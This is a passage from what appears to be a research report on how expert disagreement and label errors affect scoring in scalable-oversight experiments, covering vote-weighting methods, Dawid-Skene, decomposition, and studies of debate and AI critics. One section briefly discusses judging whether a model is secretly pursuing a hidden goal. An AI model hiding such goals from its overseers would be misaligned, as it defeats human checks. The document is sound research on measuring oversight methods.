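Researchers can also keep every item and score answers against the full split of votes, called a soft label, instead of choosing a winner. If three of five experts say "yes", a scheme that answers "yes" earns 0.6 of a point and one that answers "no" earns 0.4. A scheme that gives probabilities can earn full marks by putting 60% on "yes".

Soft labels suit ambiguous questions. For the claim about when Lawson was established, a single label would reward one reading and penalise the other, while a soft label would preserve the split vote and show that both are reasonable. Where disagreement reflects taste or different clinical philosophies, researchers may want a scheme to predict the spread of opinion itself.

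If the question has one true answer, however, soft labels reward a scheme for reproducing the experts' mistakes. When four of five experts are wrong about a claim, a scheme earns 0.8 points for repeating their mistake and 0.2 for giving the true answer. In the running example, a scheme that always sides with the majority earns one point on each of the 140 unanimous claims and two thirds of a point on each of the 60 split ones, which is 90% of the maximum. A scheme that always gives the true answer earns a percentage equal to the accuracy of a single expert, which is 88.7% with independent errors and 78.5% with the outdated textbook. The majority scheme earns 90% in both cases.

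Elangovan and colleagues argue that soft labels also fail to separate experts from guessers when the panel is deeply divided. The clearest case is an even split, where either answer earns half a point, so a scheme that produces the correct answer scores the same as a coin flip.

### Weighting experts whose accuracy is known

A plain majority vote gives every expert equal weight, so two weak experts can outvote a strong one. If three experts are 95%, 70% and 70% accurate and err independently, their majority is right 88.9% of the time, which is worse than asking the best expert alone.

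Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the weights that make the group's answer as accurate as possible. An expert with accuracy $q$ should get the weight

$$w = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

When experts err independently, the ratios that measure the strength of their evidence multiply. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, a "yes" from an expert who is right 95% of the time makes "yes" 19 times as likely as "no" (.95/.05). A "no" from an expert who is right 70% of the time divides that ratio by 2.33 (.70/.30). Adding and subtracting the logarithms of these ratios is equivalent to multiplying and dividing the ratios, so the best rule is to use each expert's logarithm as a weight, add up the weights on each side, and choose the side with the larger total.

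With natural logarithms, the 95% expert's weight is 2.94 and each 70% expert's is 0.85. The two weaker experts' combined weight of 1.69 is too small to outvote the strongest, so the weighted vote always follows the 95% expert and is right 95% of the time. *Are two better than one* gives the general condition that a majority of three beats the best member only if every pair of weights adds up to more than the third.

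Weak experts can still improve a panel's accuracy if votes are weighted. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a panel with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. A 90% member alone is right 90% of the time, a plain majority 87.7% and a weighted vote 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't.

An expert's weight depends only on that expert's accuracy, so it stays the same when the panel changes. An expert who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because a "yes" from that person is evidence for "no". If one answer is more common to begin with, researchers add a constant in its favour. For claims that are true nine times in ten, the constant is log 9.

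These weights are the best possible only when errors are independent. When errors are related, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping experts who tend to err together, finding the best rule within each group, and then treating each group as one voter. Suppose three of five experts trained together and always give the same answer, and all five are 80% accurate. In a plain vote those three always win, so the panel is right 80% of the time. If the three count as one voter and the other two err independently, the majority of the three votes is right 89.6% of the time. But the experimenter has to know which experts to group, and may not be able to tell from agreement figures.

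### Estimating accuracy from the votes

Experimenters usually don't know how accurate their experts are. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each expert's accuracy from the answers alone. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from their records, and researchers have since used the method widely on labels from online workers.

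The method describes each expert by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the expert gives each answer for each true answer. A perfect expert's table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The table can show, for example, that a doctor rarely misses a disease but often reports it in healthy people, which a single accuracy figure would hide. The method assumes that experts' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out.

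The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the experts:

1. Give every item a provisional label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and calculate each expert's confusion matrix and how common each answer is.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every item.
4. Return to step 2, but count each item in proportion to its probabilities. An item that is 70% likely to be "yes" counts as .7 of a "yes" item and .3 of a "no" item.
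5. Stop when the figures hardly change.

In step 3, the probability that item $i$ has true answer $c$ is

$$P(y_i^*=c \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_c \prod_e \theta_e(v_{ie}\mid c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of items with true answer $c$, and $\theta_e(v_{ie}\mid c)$ is the chance that expert $e$ gives the answer $v_{ie}$ actually recorded for that item when the true answer is $c$.

In the version of the running example with unequal experts, pairs of experts agreed on 172, 160 and 148 of the 200 claims. So all three agreed on 140 claims, while Expert 1 disagreed with the other two on 8, Expert 2 on 20 and Expert 3 on 32. To simplify the calculation, we assume that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that each expert is equally accurate on both.

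In step 1, the majority supplies the provisional labels. In step 2, Expert 1 matches them on 192 claims, Expert 2 on 180 and Expert 3 on 168, so their estimated accuracies are 96%, 90% and 84%. The corresponding odds of being right are 24, 9 and 5.25. In step 3, for the eight claims on which Expert 1 disagrees with both other experts, the odds that Expert 1 is right are 24/(9 × 5.25) = .51, a probability of 34%. The majority is still more likely to be right on these claims, but its answer is no longer treated as certain. The same calculation for the other claims gives the first column of percentages below.

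| Votes | Claims | Probability that the majority is right, first round | Same, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 140 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Expert 1 stands alone | 8 | 66% | 46% |
| Expert 2 stands alone | 20 | 93% | 96% |
| Expert 3 stands alone | 32 | 98% | 98% |

When the algorithm returns to step 2, Expert 1 gets partial credit for those eight claims, and the estimated accuracies become 96.2%, 88.9% and 82.3%. This raises the estimated probability that Expert 1's lone answers are correct in the next round, which raises Expert 1's estimated accuracy again. By about the seventh round, that probability passes 50%. The accuracies settle at 97.4%, 87.9% and 81.6%, the same values given by the exact formula for independent errors. At that point, the algorithm accepts Expert 1's answers on the eight claims instead of the majority's.

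Even if every assumption holds, Expert 1 has only a 54% chance of being right on each of those eight claims, so changing the labels gains less than one correct label on average. The gain can be larger when panels are bigger or experts differ more.

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* notes that the quality of the method's solutions is also hard to characterise, because the algorithm can settle on one that is not the best. The basic model also ignores differences in difficulty between items, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. If experts are all nearly perfect on easy items and guess on hard ones, the model assigns each expert a single middling accuracy for both.

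### A recent test of rater models

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, tested whether modelling individual raters improves the scoring of AI systems. Their method estimates confusion matrices with essentially the same steps as Dawid and Skene's, but it gives each answer its expected credit instead of choosing a final label. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being partly correct, which is worth half a point, earns the system 0.85 points. The system's score is its average credit across answers.

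They first simulated six AI systems whose true quality was known, so they could measure the error in each system's score. They varied the number of labels per item, the share of hard items, the gaps in quality between systems, and the proportions of strict, lenient and adversarial raters. The figures below are typical errors on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated as the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

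| Simulated condition | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per item | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 9 labels per item | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| No adversarial raters | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 40% adversarial raters | 9.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

Dawid and Skene's method had the lowest error in all 24 reported settings. In Bonagiri and colleagues' results, STABLEVAL had slightly more error than majority vote in six settings, although they write that it consistently had less. One of the six used three labels per item, a likely panel size when raters are expensive experts. Rater models helped most when many raters were adversarial, which is unlikely on an expert panel.

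The choice of method hardly affected how the systems were ranked. Even with 40% adversarial raters, majority vote ranked them with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for Dawid–Skene and 99.8% for STABLEVAL. As with the spam filters, poor labels distorted the systems' scores much more than their ranking.

Bonagiri and colleagues then used four real datasets. Because these have no known true scores, the researchers measured stability instead, by repeatedly choosing a random subset of the raters and checking how much the ranking of the systems changed. On MT-Bench, with 65 raters and six language models, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged .26 places under majority vote, .22 under Dawid–Skene and .20 under STABLEVAL. With all the raters included, STABLEVAL and majority vote ranked the six models identically, but their scores differed more. Vicuna-13B, for example, scored 48% under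 majority vote and 62% under STABLEVAL, and nothing in the data shows which figure is nearer the truth.

MT-Bench is also an imperfect test of disagreement. The original raters compared two models' responses and judged which was better. Bonagiri and colleagues converted a win into "correct", a tie into "partial" and a loss into "incorrect". A middling response could therefore be labelled "correct" when paired with a weak response and "incorrect" when paired with a strong one, even if all the raters agreed. This is probably part of why agreement fell from about 80% on the original comparisons to 53% after the conversion.

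The other datasets give less support. Two compared only two systems each, and all three methods ranked those systems identically every time. On the last, which had 39 medical summaries and two raters, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote (.59 places against .50). Two raters give little information about which of them is more reliable.

A ranking can be stable without being accurate. If every expert learned from the same outdated textbook, dropping a few of them will barely change the ranking. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independent errors and may fail when raters share biases or influence each other.

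### When two experts outvote a better one

Rater models score each expert mainly by how well their answers fit with everyone else's. This idea is older than the recent software. One of Grofman and colleagues' thirteen theorems concerns grading a true-false exam without an answer key, based on how often each person agrees with the majority. The theorem assumes that errors are independent, in which case good experts tend to agree with the majority.

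If errors are related, this way of scoring can rank the experts in the wrong order. Suppose Expert 1 answers all 200 claims correctly. Experts 2 and 3 learned from the outdated textbook and give the same wrong answer to 20 claims, and each also makes ten mistakes that nobody else makes. They outvote Expert 1 on the 20 textbook claims.

| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Final Dawid–Skene estimate |
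|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Expert 2 | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Expert 3 | 85% | 95% | 95% |

The algorithm treats each of Expert 1's 20 correct dissents as a mistake, so it gives Expert 1, who is always right, the lowest weight. On those 20 claims, it assigns the majority's wrong answer a probability of about 97.5%. The labels are right on 90% of claims, the same as with a plain majority, but the high probabilities on the wrong labels are misleading. Running more rounds doesn't help, because the estimates already fit the pattern of votes exactly.

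### Weights from questions with known answers

To avoid this problem, researchers can test the experts on questions whose answers don't come from the panel. Suppose the three experts also judge 100 claims with known answers, and the textbook is wrong on the same proportion of these as of the original 200. Expert 1 gets all 100 right and the others get 85 each. A perfect score would give an infinite weight, so researchers might add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each expert's record. Expert 1's weight is then 4.6 and the others' are 1.7 each. Expert 1 outweighs the other two together, and the weighted vote is right on all 200 original claims.

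Known answers can also give Dawid and Skene's algorithm a better starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm to combine labels from two language-model classifiers. With two raters, every disagreement is a tie, so a majority vote can't start the process. The study instead used 400 human labels to set the initial estimates of each classifier's errors. The labels help only to the extent that they are correct, and later rounds can still move the estimates away from their starting values.

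Roger Cooke developed a more elaborate method, the classical model, for experts who estimate uncertain quantities. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions whose true values the researchers know or will soon learn.

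The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall where the expert's numbers imply. On 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below the lowest number, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest. If an expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, the usual approximation gives a score of about .62, meaning that chance alone would often produce a mismatch this large. If the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, the score is about .006. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a chosen cut-off.

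Statistical accuracy mostly determines an expert's weight, because it can differ between experts by a factor of 100 or more, while information scores differ much less. An overconfident expert therefore can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. The drawback is that the weights are sensitive to luck. In the example, moving four of the 20 true values from the middle ranges to the outer ones cuts an expert's weight about a hundredfold.

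Cooke's method fits forecasting experiments better than most other rules. Researchers who need labels for events in 2035 could test the panel on events that will happen before the experiment ends. But experts who predict the next month well may not predict the next decade well, and the test questions must include the kinds of questions that mislead people. Weighting also cannot recover a true answer that none of the experts gave.

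### Asking experts to predict the vote

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can pick out a correct minority answer without test questions. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than predicted. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many people to get it wrong.

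The "surprisingly popular" rule could correct a textbook error if some experts know about the error. Suppose seven of ten experts follow the textbook and answer "yes", and they expect 90% of the panel to do the same. The other three have read a newer study and answer "no", but they know what the textbook says and expect 80% to answer "yes". The average prediction is 87% "yes" and 13% "no", but the actual vote is 70% "yes" and 30% "no". The rule selects "no" because it gets more votes than predicted. A majority vote would choose "yes", and so would a weighted vote with weights learned from agreement.

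The rule works only if an informed minority understands why their colleagues disagree with them. In the running example, the textbook misled all three experts, so there is no correct minority. The rule can also fail on small panels. Suppose nine of ten experts correctly answer "yes" and expect 98% of the panel to agree, while one mistaken expert answers "no" and expects 90% to answer "yes". The average prediction for "no" is about 3%, but "no" gets 10% of the votes, so the rule selects the wrong answer. In a panel of three, a single unexpected dissenting vote is a third of the total, so the dissenting answer would usually win.

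## Expert disagreement about sub-questions in oversight experiments

When an oversight scheme builds its final answer from smaller answers, experts can disagree about the smaller answers, how they fit together, or both. A label for only the final answer doesn't show these disagreements.

Suppose a claim is true only if a factory closed in 2019 and pollution was the reason. One expert accepts that pollution was the reason but thinks the factory closed in 2020. Another accepts the date but blames rising rents. Both mark the claim false, so they agree on the final answer but disagree on both sub-questions. If the factory did close in 2019 because of pollution, both labels are wrong.

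If a third expert accepts both parts, two of the three experts accept the date and two accept the reason, but two reject the claim as a whole. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The experimenter has to decide whether the panel votes on the parts or on the whole. If each expert is right about each part 90% of the time and all errors are independent, voting on the parts gives the right label for 94.5% of true claims, while voting on the whole does so for 90.5%. For claims with one false part, voting on the whole is slightly more accurate (97.7% against 97.3%).

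Experts can also agree on every sub-question and still reach different overall answers. Two reviewers may both find that a kettle boils quickly, pours badly and costs little, yet one may give it four stars and the other two. Better labels for the sub-questions would not resolve this, because the reviewers disagree only about how much each quality matters.

### How errors in sub-labels add up

If a final answer needs five sub-labels, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of the time (.95⁵ = .774). The figure would be 75% if no question had more than one wrong sub-label, and 95% if the errors always fell on the same questions. Errors that coincide therefore lower accuracy less than independent errors do here, although they lower the accuracy of a majority vote more.

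The final label can be right even when a sub-label is wrong. The next table assumes that errors are independent and that the claim is true only if all five of its parts are true.

| Parts that are actually false | All five sub-labels right | Final label right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| One | 77.4% | 95.9% |
| Two | 77.4% | 99.8% |

One mistake by the experts is enough to get a true claim labelled false, whereas a false claim is labelled true only if they miss every false part and make no other mistake. Among 200 claims, half of them wholly true and half with one false part, about 23 true claims would be labelled false and only four false claims labelled true. Reference accuracy would be about 87%, and a perfect scheme would be marked wrong mostly for accepting true claims. A strict rule inside a scheme likewise produces more errors on true claims than on false ones, which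 may partly explain why Ought's film-review scheme rejected claims that an expert had marked true.

Under other rules for combining the parts, an error in one part is less likely to make the final label wrong. One such rule takes the answer that most of the five parts favour. The label is then right 99.9% of the time if all five parts favour the same answer, and 87% of the time if they really split three to two.

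### Scoring the answer, the parts or the combination

An experimenter can score a scheme's final answers, its answers to the sub-questions, or how it combines those answers. To score the combining step separately, the experimenter supplies the answers to the sub-questions and asks what follows from them.

Suppose two schemes check those 200 claims. The lax scheme answers every part correctly but accepts a claim if at least four of its five parts pass. The strict scheme gets each part right 90% of the time and accepts a claim only if all five pass. For the measured figures below, the sub-labels are 95% accurate, the final labels are built from them, and the schemes' errors are assumed to be independent of the labels' errors.

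| What the experimenter scores | Lax scheme: true accuracy | Lax scheme: measured | Strict scheme: true accuracy | Strict scheme: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part | 100% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Combination, with the correct parts supplied | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Final answer | 50% | 41% | 76% | 72% |

The strict scheme correctly gets the higher final score, but the final scores do not show why the lax scheme does badly. Someone who saw only the scores for the parts would choose the wrong scheme. The scores for the combination show where the fault is, and errors in the sub-labels do not affect them, because the experimenter can stipulate the answers to the parts ("suppose the factory closed in 2020"). If those answers must be weighed against each other, though, experts may still disagree about what follows from them.

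Scoring five parts takes five times as many labels as scoring the final answer, and when a language model writes its own sub-questions, labels for one scheme's parts may be useless for another's. Scoring only the final answer allows a comparison between schemes that divide the question differently, but it also gives full marks to a scheme that rejects the factory claim for the wrong reason.

### When easier parts are enough

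Bowkis and colleagues expect some disagreement to remain however the question is divided. They consider tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI model is safe. One sub-question might be how much an experiment on a different model, built to misbehave, reveals about whether the new model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Experts may well disagree about that, although most proposals for oversight by decomposition assume that one person can judge each sub-question clearly and correctly. A wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

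They argue that decomposition is still useful as long as people find each part easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

The arithmetic above suggests that making each part easier than the whole question is not enough. Suppose experts judge a whole question correctly 90% of the time and each of its five parts correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent, all five parts are right only 77% of the time. Accuracy on each part would have to reach 97.9% for all five to be right as often as the direct answer. If experts judge the whole correctly only 80% of the time, 95.6% per part is enough. Decomposition can therefore help most on questions that experts often get wrong. The required accuracy per part is also lower if errors tend to fall on the same questions, or if the final answer can still be right despite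 a mistake or two.

Combining the parts is a separate difficulty. In debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, the claim breaks down into a deductive argument, so the parts are simple to recombine. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that their uncertainties are correlated. They describe ten papers that all find a model safe but may all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the papers would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 50% to 0.1% if they were independent. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is, the probability is about 5%. Two experts who agree about each paper could therefore reach conclusions that differ fiftyfold if only one of them accounts for the shared theory.

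To test the condition, experimenters would need true answers to the whole questions and their sub-questions from a source other than the panel. They would randomly assign similar judges to answer either the whole questions or the sub-questions, with the same total time, and compare accuracy. They would also have to record how often errors on the sub-questions coincide, and how often judges reach the right conclusion when given correct answers to the sub-questions. Agreement alone cannot replace these measurements, since all the judges may make the same mistake on a sub-question.

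Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that are hard for a layperson to judge but easy for a specialist, with the specialist's evaluation as the correct answer. This works for sub-questions on which specialists agree, but their argument is about sub-questions on which specialists disagree, where the specialist's evaluation would be least reliable. They also suggest using research problems solved after a model's training data ended. A known result answers the whole question, but it may not settle how much weight each earlier experiment deserved.

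### Four experiments and their labels

Recent oversight experiments have taken their labels from different sources. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) combined people with an AI program to check facts. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave people sub-questions to help them check an AI model's answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had two AI models work through a disagreement before a weaker model chose an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weak model spot a stronger model's mistakes.

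| Experiment | Source of the labels | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Majority of three trained fact-checkers | AI alone 87.7%; AI and people 89.3%; AI and people shown evidence 91.3% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Textbook questions checked by experts; translations written by one expert and checked by another | With sub-questions 73%; without 74% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Answer keys of three benchmarks | Collaboration 62.1%; debate 49.2% |
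| Elasky and colleagues | Software tests and hidden puzzle solutions | A critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models, and made no difference for two |

Measured accuracy can differ from true accuracy by at most the share of wrong labels, 1−*r*. When two methods are scored on the same items, a wrong label can raise one score and lower the other, so the measured gap between them can be wrong by up to twice that share. Label errors could therefore account for an entire gain if the share of wrong labels is at least half as large as the gain. This is a worst case, in which nearly every wrong label favours the method that appears better.

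### Labels from a small panel

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model gave real users. Their AI program splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and calls the sentence accurate only if every claim is. The panel labeled only whole sentences, so the researchers can tell how often the program's final verdict matched the panel's, but not how often the program was right about an individual claim. They also acknowledge that some of the program's evidence may be sound even when its verdict is wrong.

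The researchers reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, but that impression does not give a value for *r*. If the trained fact-checkers were as accurate as the experts in the running example and made errors independently, their majority vote would be wrong on about 3.5% of the sentences (67).

Individual crowd workers matched the labels 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes did so 80.6% of the time. The program scored 87.7% overall, but on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, it scored 60.5% and the crowd's majority scored 71.3%. Letting people decide these sentences raised the overall score to 89.3%, which means about 30 more sentences matched the labels. When people saw the program's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, their majority score on these sentences rose to 84.5% and the overall score to 91.3%, or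 about 70 more matches than the program achieved alone.

About 15 wrong labels could account for the smaller gain if, in each case, the crowd repeated the panel's mistake and the program did not. That is only 5% of the 280 sentences, and labels are probably less reliable on sentences the program found hard. The crowd workers and the fact-checkers were all people reading the web, so they may have shared some misreadings. The gain of 1.6 points also calls for caution because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they report the result.

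The larger gain is harder to attribute to such errors, since it would take about 35 of them, or one in eight of the 280 labels. Label errors unrelated to anyone's answers would have made both gains look smaller than they were.

### Labels from textbooks and answer keys

The second study by Recchia and colleagues comes closest of the four to testing whether sub-questions help people. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. All participants saw an answer with reasoning from the language model GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received six sub-questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

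Some of the sub-questions were much easier than the main question. In one Lojban item, the task was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Two of the sub-questions were about what those words mean, which anyone can look up. Another was whether any nuances or idioms might affect the translation, which is not obviously easier to answer than which translation is better.

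Participants with sub-questions scored 73%, no better than the 74% scored by those without. The quality of the sub-questions may partly explain this. Domain experts reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 28 of the 72 sub-questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, including 10 of 18 for surgery and 4 of 18 for Lojban. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence against decomposition in general. Nobody scored the participants' answers to the sub-questions, so it is unclear whether those who reached a wrong conclusion had researched the sub-questions badly or had researched them well and reasoned badly from the answers.

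Recchia and colleagues also tried decomposition without people. A language model broke each question and its own answer into smaller facts, a program checked these against web searches, and the model then gave a final verdict. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

The labels for the law and surgery questions came from exam and textbook material. The researchers reworded the questions so that participants could not find them online, and experts checked that each still had one clear answer. For Lojban, one expert wrote the questions and another validated them. A few wrong labels would have little effect on the comparison, because both groups answered the same 48 questions. If the groups' answers to a mislabelled question differed by ten percentage points, correcting the label would change the gap between their average scores by 0.4 points. In a separate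 group of ten people without AI help, one person matched the labels on 43 of the 48 questions using web searches. This is informal evidence that the labels were mostly right, because such a score would be unlikely if many were wrong, unless the websites repeated the textbooks' mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues took their labels from the answer keys of GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions. They kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and only one had the answer in the key. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for five rounds. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the crux of their disagreement, which could be a premise, a reasoning step or a sub-question, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

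Debate's average of 49.2% is about what the judge would get by picking one of the two models' answers at random. The collaborative average of 62.1% mostly reflects the two models' behavior rather than the judge's. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, one of the judges adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. Nobody labelled the cruxes, so the experiment does not show whether the models agreed because they had resolved the sub-question correctly. If the answer key is wrong and both models converge on the true answer, the case counts as a failure.

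Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 points overall, but the gain differed widely between the two pairs of models. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 4.3 points, which wrong labels on just over 2% of the questions could explain in the worst case. For GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it was 21.3 points, and explaining that would require wrong labels on more than 10% of the questions. Collaboration beat a simpler baseline, in which the judge read separate arguments from the two models, by only 5.1 points on average.

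An error rate for the full benchmarks would not necessarily apply to these 620 cases. Questions that are hard for two strong models may also have been hard for the people who wrote the key, so disputed questions could have more wrong labels than the rest. But if the key is wrong and both models give the true answer, neither matches the key and the question is excluded. Jiang and colleagues note that it is harder to guarantee a well-defined correct answer when disagreements arise naturally.

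### Labels that do not depend on a panel

Expert disagreement is not a problem for the labels that Elasky and colleagues used. In their experiments, a strong model writes a computer program or solves a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The programs, written for 976 competition problems, count as correct if they pass a set of tests. Answers to the 120 puzzles, which come from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, count as correct if they exactly match a hidden grid of coloured squares. The first study by Recchia and colleagues also had some labels of this kind. A quarter of its questions asked which of two Lojban sentences was grammatical, and a parser supplied the answer by applying the language's formal grammar.

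These labels can still be wrong. A program that fails a valid test is faulty, but one that passes every test may have a bug that none of them covers. Some tests also check for behavior that the problem doesn't specify. Elasky and colleagues found such mismatches in BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, when the AI models' debates drew attention to them. They could then compare the test with the written problem, which is a more definite check than asking another expert for an opinion.

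With objective labels, they could also measure how well each participant judged answers. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge who approves everything does not score well just because the set is easy. Adding a critic raised this score by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6. For a pair of Qwen models, the gain was 14.0 points with one set of judge instructions and 7.3 with a simpler set. Two other pairs did not benefit. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers that they would otherwise have approved.

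The results also suggest that easier parts are not always enough. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking an answer than at producing one, so the critic's task was easier than the original question. But the critic helped only in the three pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairs, the judges also usually tested the critic's objections for themselves. In one pair that did not benefit, the judge did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

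## Correct answers that the panel's labels mark as wrong

When an oversight scheme correctly answers a question that its panel got wrong, the panel's label counts the answer as an error. As the scheme improves, these correct answers make up a growing share of its apparent errors.

### Four groups of items

Suppose a scheme and a panel answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no items. Each is right on 900, and both are wrong on 50. Both are therefore right on 850 items, only the scheme is right on 50, and only the panel is right on another 50.

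| Scheme | Panel | Items | Scheme's mark | Does it deserve the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 850 | Correct | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | Wrong | No |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | Wrong | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | Correct | No |

The scheme loses 50 marks for correct answers that the panel labeled wrong and gains 50 for answers that repeat the panel's mistakes. Its measured accuracy of 90% equals its true accuracy only because these two groups of answers happen to be the same size.

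The experimenter sees 100 disagreements and can't tell from the answers alone which of them are the scheme's mistakes. If errors on yes-or-no items are independent, the share of the scheme's apparent errors that are really correct answers is

$$\frac{a(1-r)}{a(1-r)+(1-a)r}.$$

| True accuracy of the scheme | Share of apparent errors that are correct answers, if 90% of labels are right | Same, if 96.3% of labels are right |
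|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 13% |
| 90% | 50% | 26% |
| 95% | 68% | 42% |
| 99% | 92% | 79% |

When a scheme is 99% accurate and the panel's labels are 90% accurate, eleven of every twelve answers that the labels mark as wrong are correct. If developers studied these apparent errors to improve the scheme, most of their changes would make it repeat the panel's mistakes.

In three recent projects, people rechecked expert labels, which gives some idea of how often such labels are wrong. None of the projects was designed to test decomposition.

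### Disputed labels in 1,020 abstracts

Researchers in Switzerland had eight small language models answer two questions about the abstracts of 1,020 rheumatology trials: whether the trial tested a drug, and how many patients it randomised. The human labels came from ordinary adjudication, in which two health professionals answered separately and a third decided where they differed. When at least four models agreed on an answer that contradicted the label, a fourth reviewer rechecked the abstract and could read the models' explanations.

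| Question | Labels that at least four models disputed | Labels the fourth reviewer changed | Labels that stood | Resulting accuracy of the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial test a drug? | 88 | 38 | 50 | 96.3% |
| How many patients? | 45 | 18 | 27 | 98.3% |

In the vast majority of disputed cases, the first two reviewers had already disagreed with each other. The models were therefore mostly disputing the third reviewer's decisions, and the fourth reviewer often disagreed with the third. On the drug question, 37 of the 38 changes were from "drug" to "not a drug". Random errors would probably have been more mixed, so the human reviewers may have shared a habit, or the definition of a drug trial may have been ambiguous.

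One source of human error in the patient numbers is addition, because some abstracts give only the size of each treatment group. Single reviewers were 23 percentage points less accurate on those abstracts. Adjudication corrected most of their mistakes, but the final labels were right on only 97% of those abstracts, compared with 99.9% where no sum was needed. The models were only three to six points less accurate on them.

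The figures of 96.3% and 98.3% are best read as upper limits, because the fourth reviewer never saw abstracts on which the humans and the models made the same mistake, or on which fewer than four models objected.

The researchers then scored the models and the original human labels against the revised labels. When at least four of the five models agreed on the drug question, their shared answer was right in a median of 97.8% of cases, which is better than the original human labels. But that many models agreed on only about 87% of the abstracts, probably the easier ones, while the human figure covers all 1,020. Each model also answered each question in one go, so the result doesn't show whether splitting questions up helps.

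### A workflow that splits up systematic reviews

otto-SR does split up its work. It is a set of language-model programs for systematic reviews, which collect and combine the studies on a medical question. The programs screen articles, extract data from the ones that qualify, and judge how far weaknesses in each study might have biased its results. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tests data extraction on 4,495 data points from 495 studies. The reference labels came from a blinded adjudication of the data in the published reviews. Without it, every mistake in a published review would have counted against any answer that corrected the mistake. otto-SR was right on 93.1% of the data points, and graduate-level human researchers on 79.7%.

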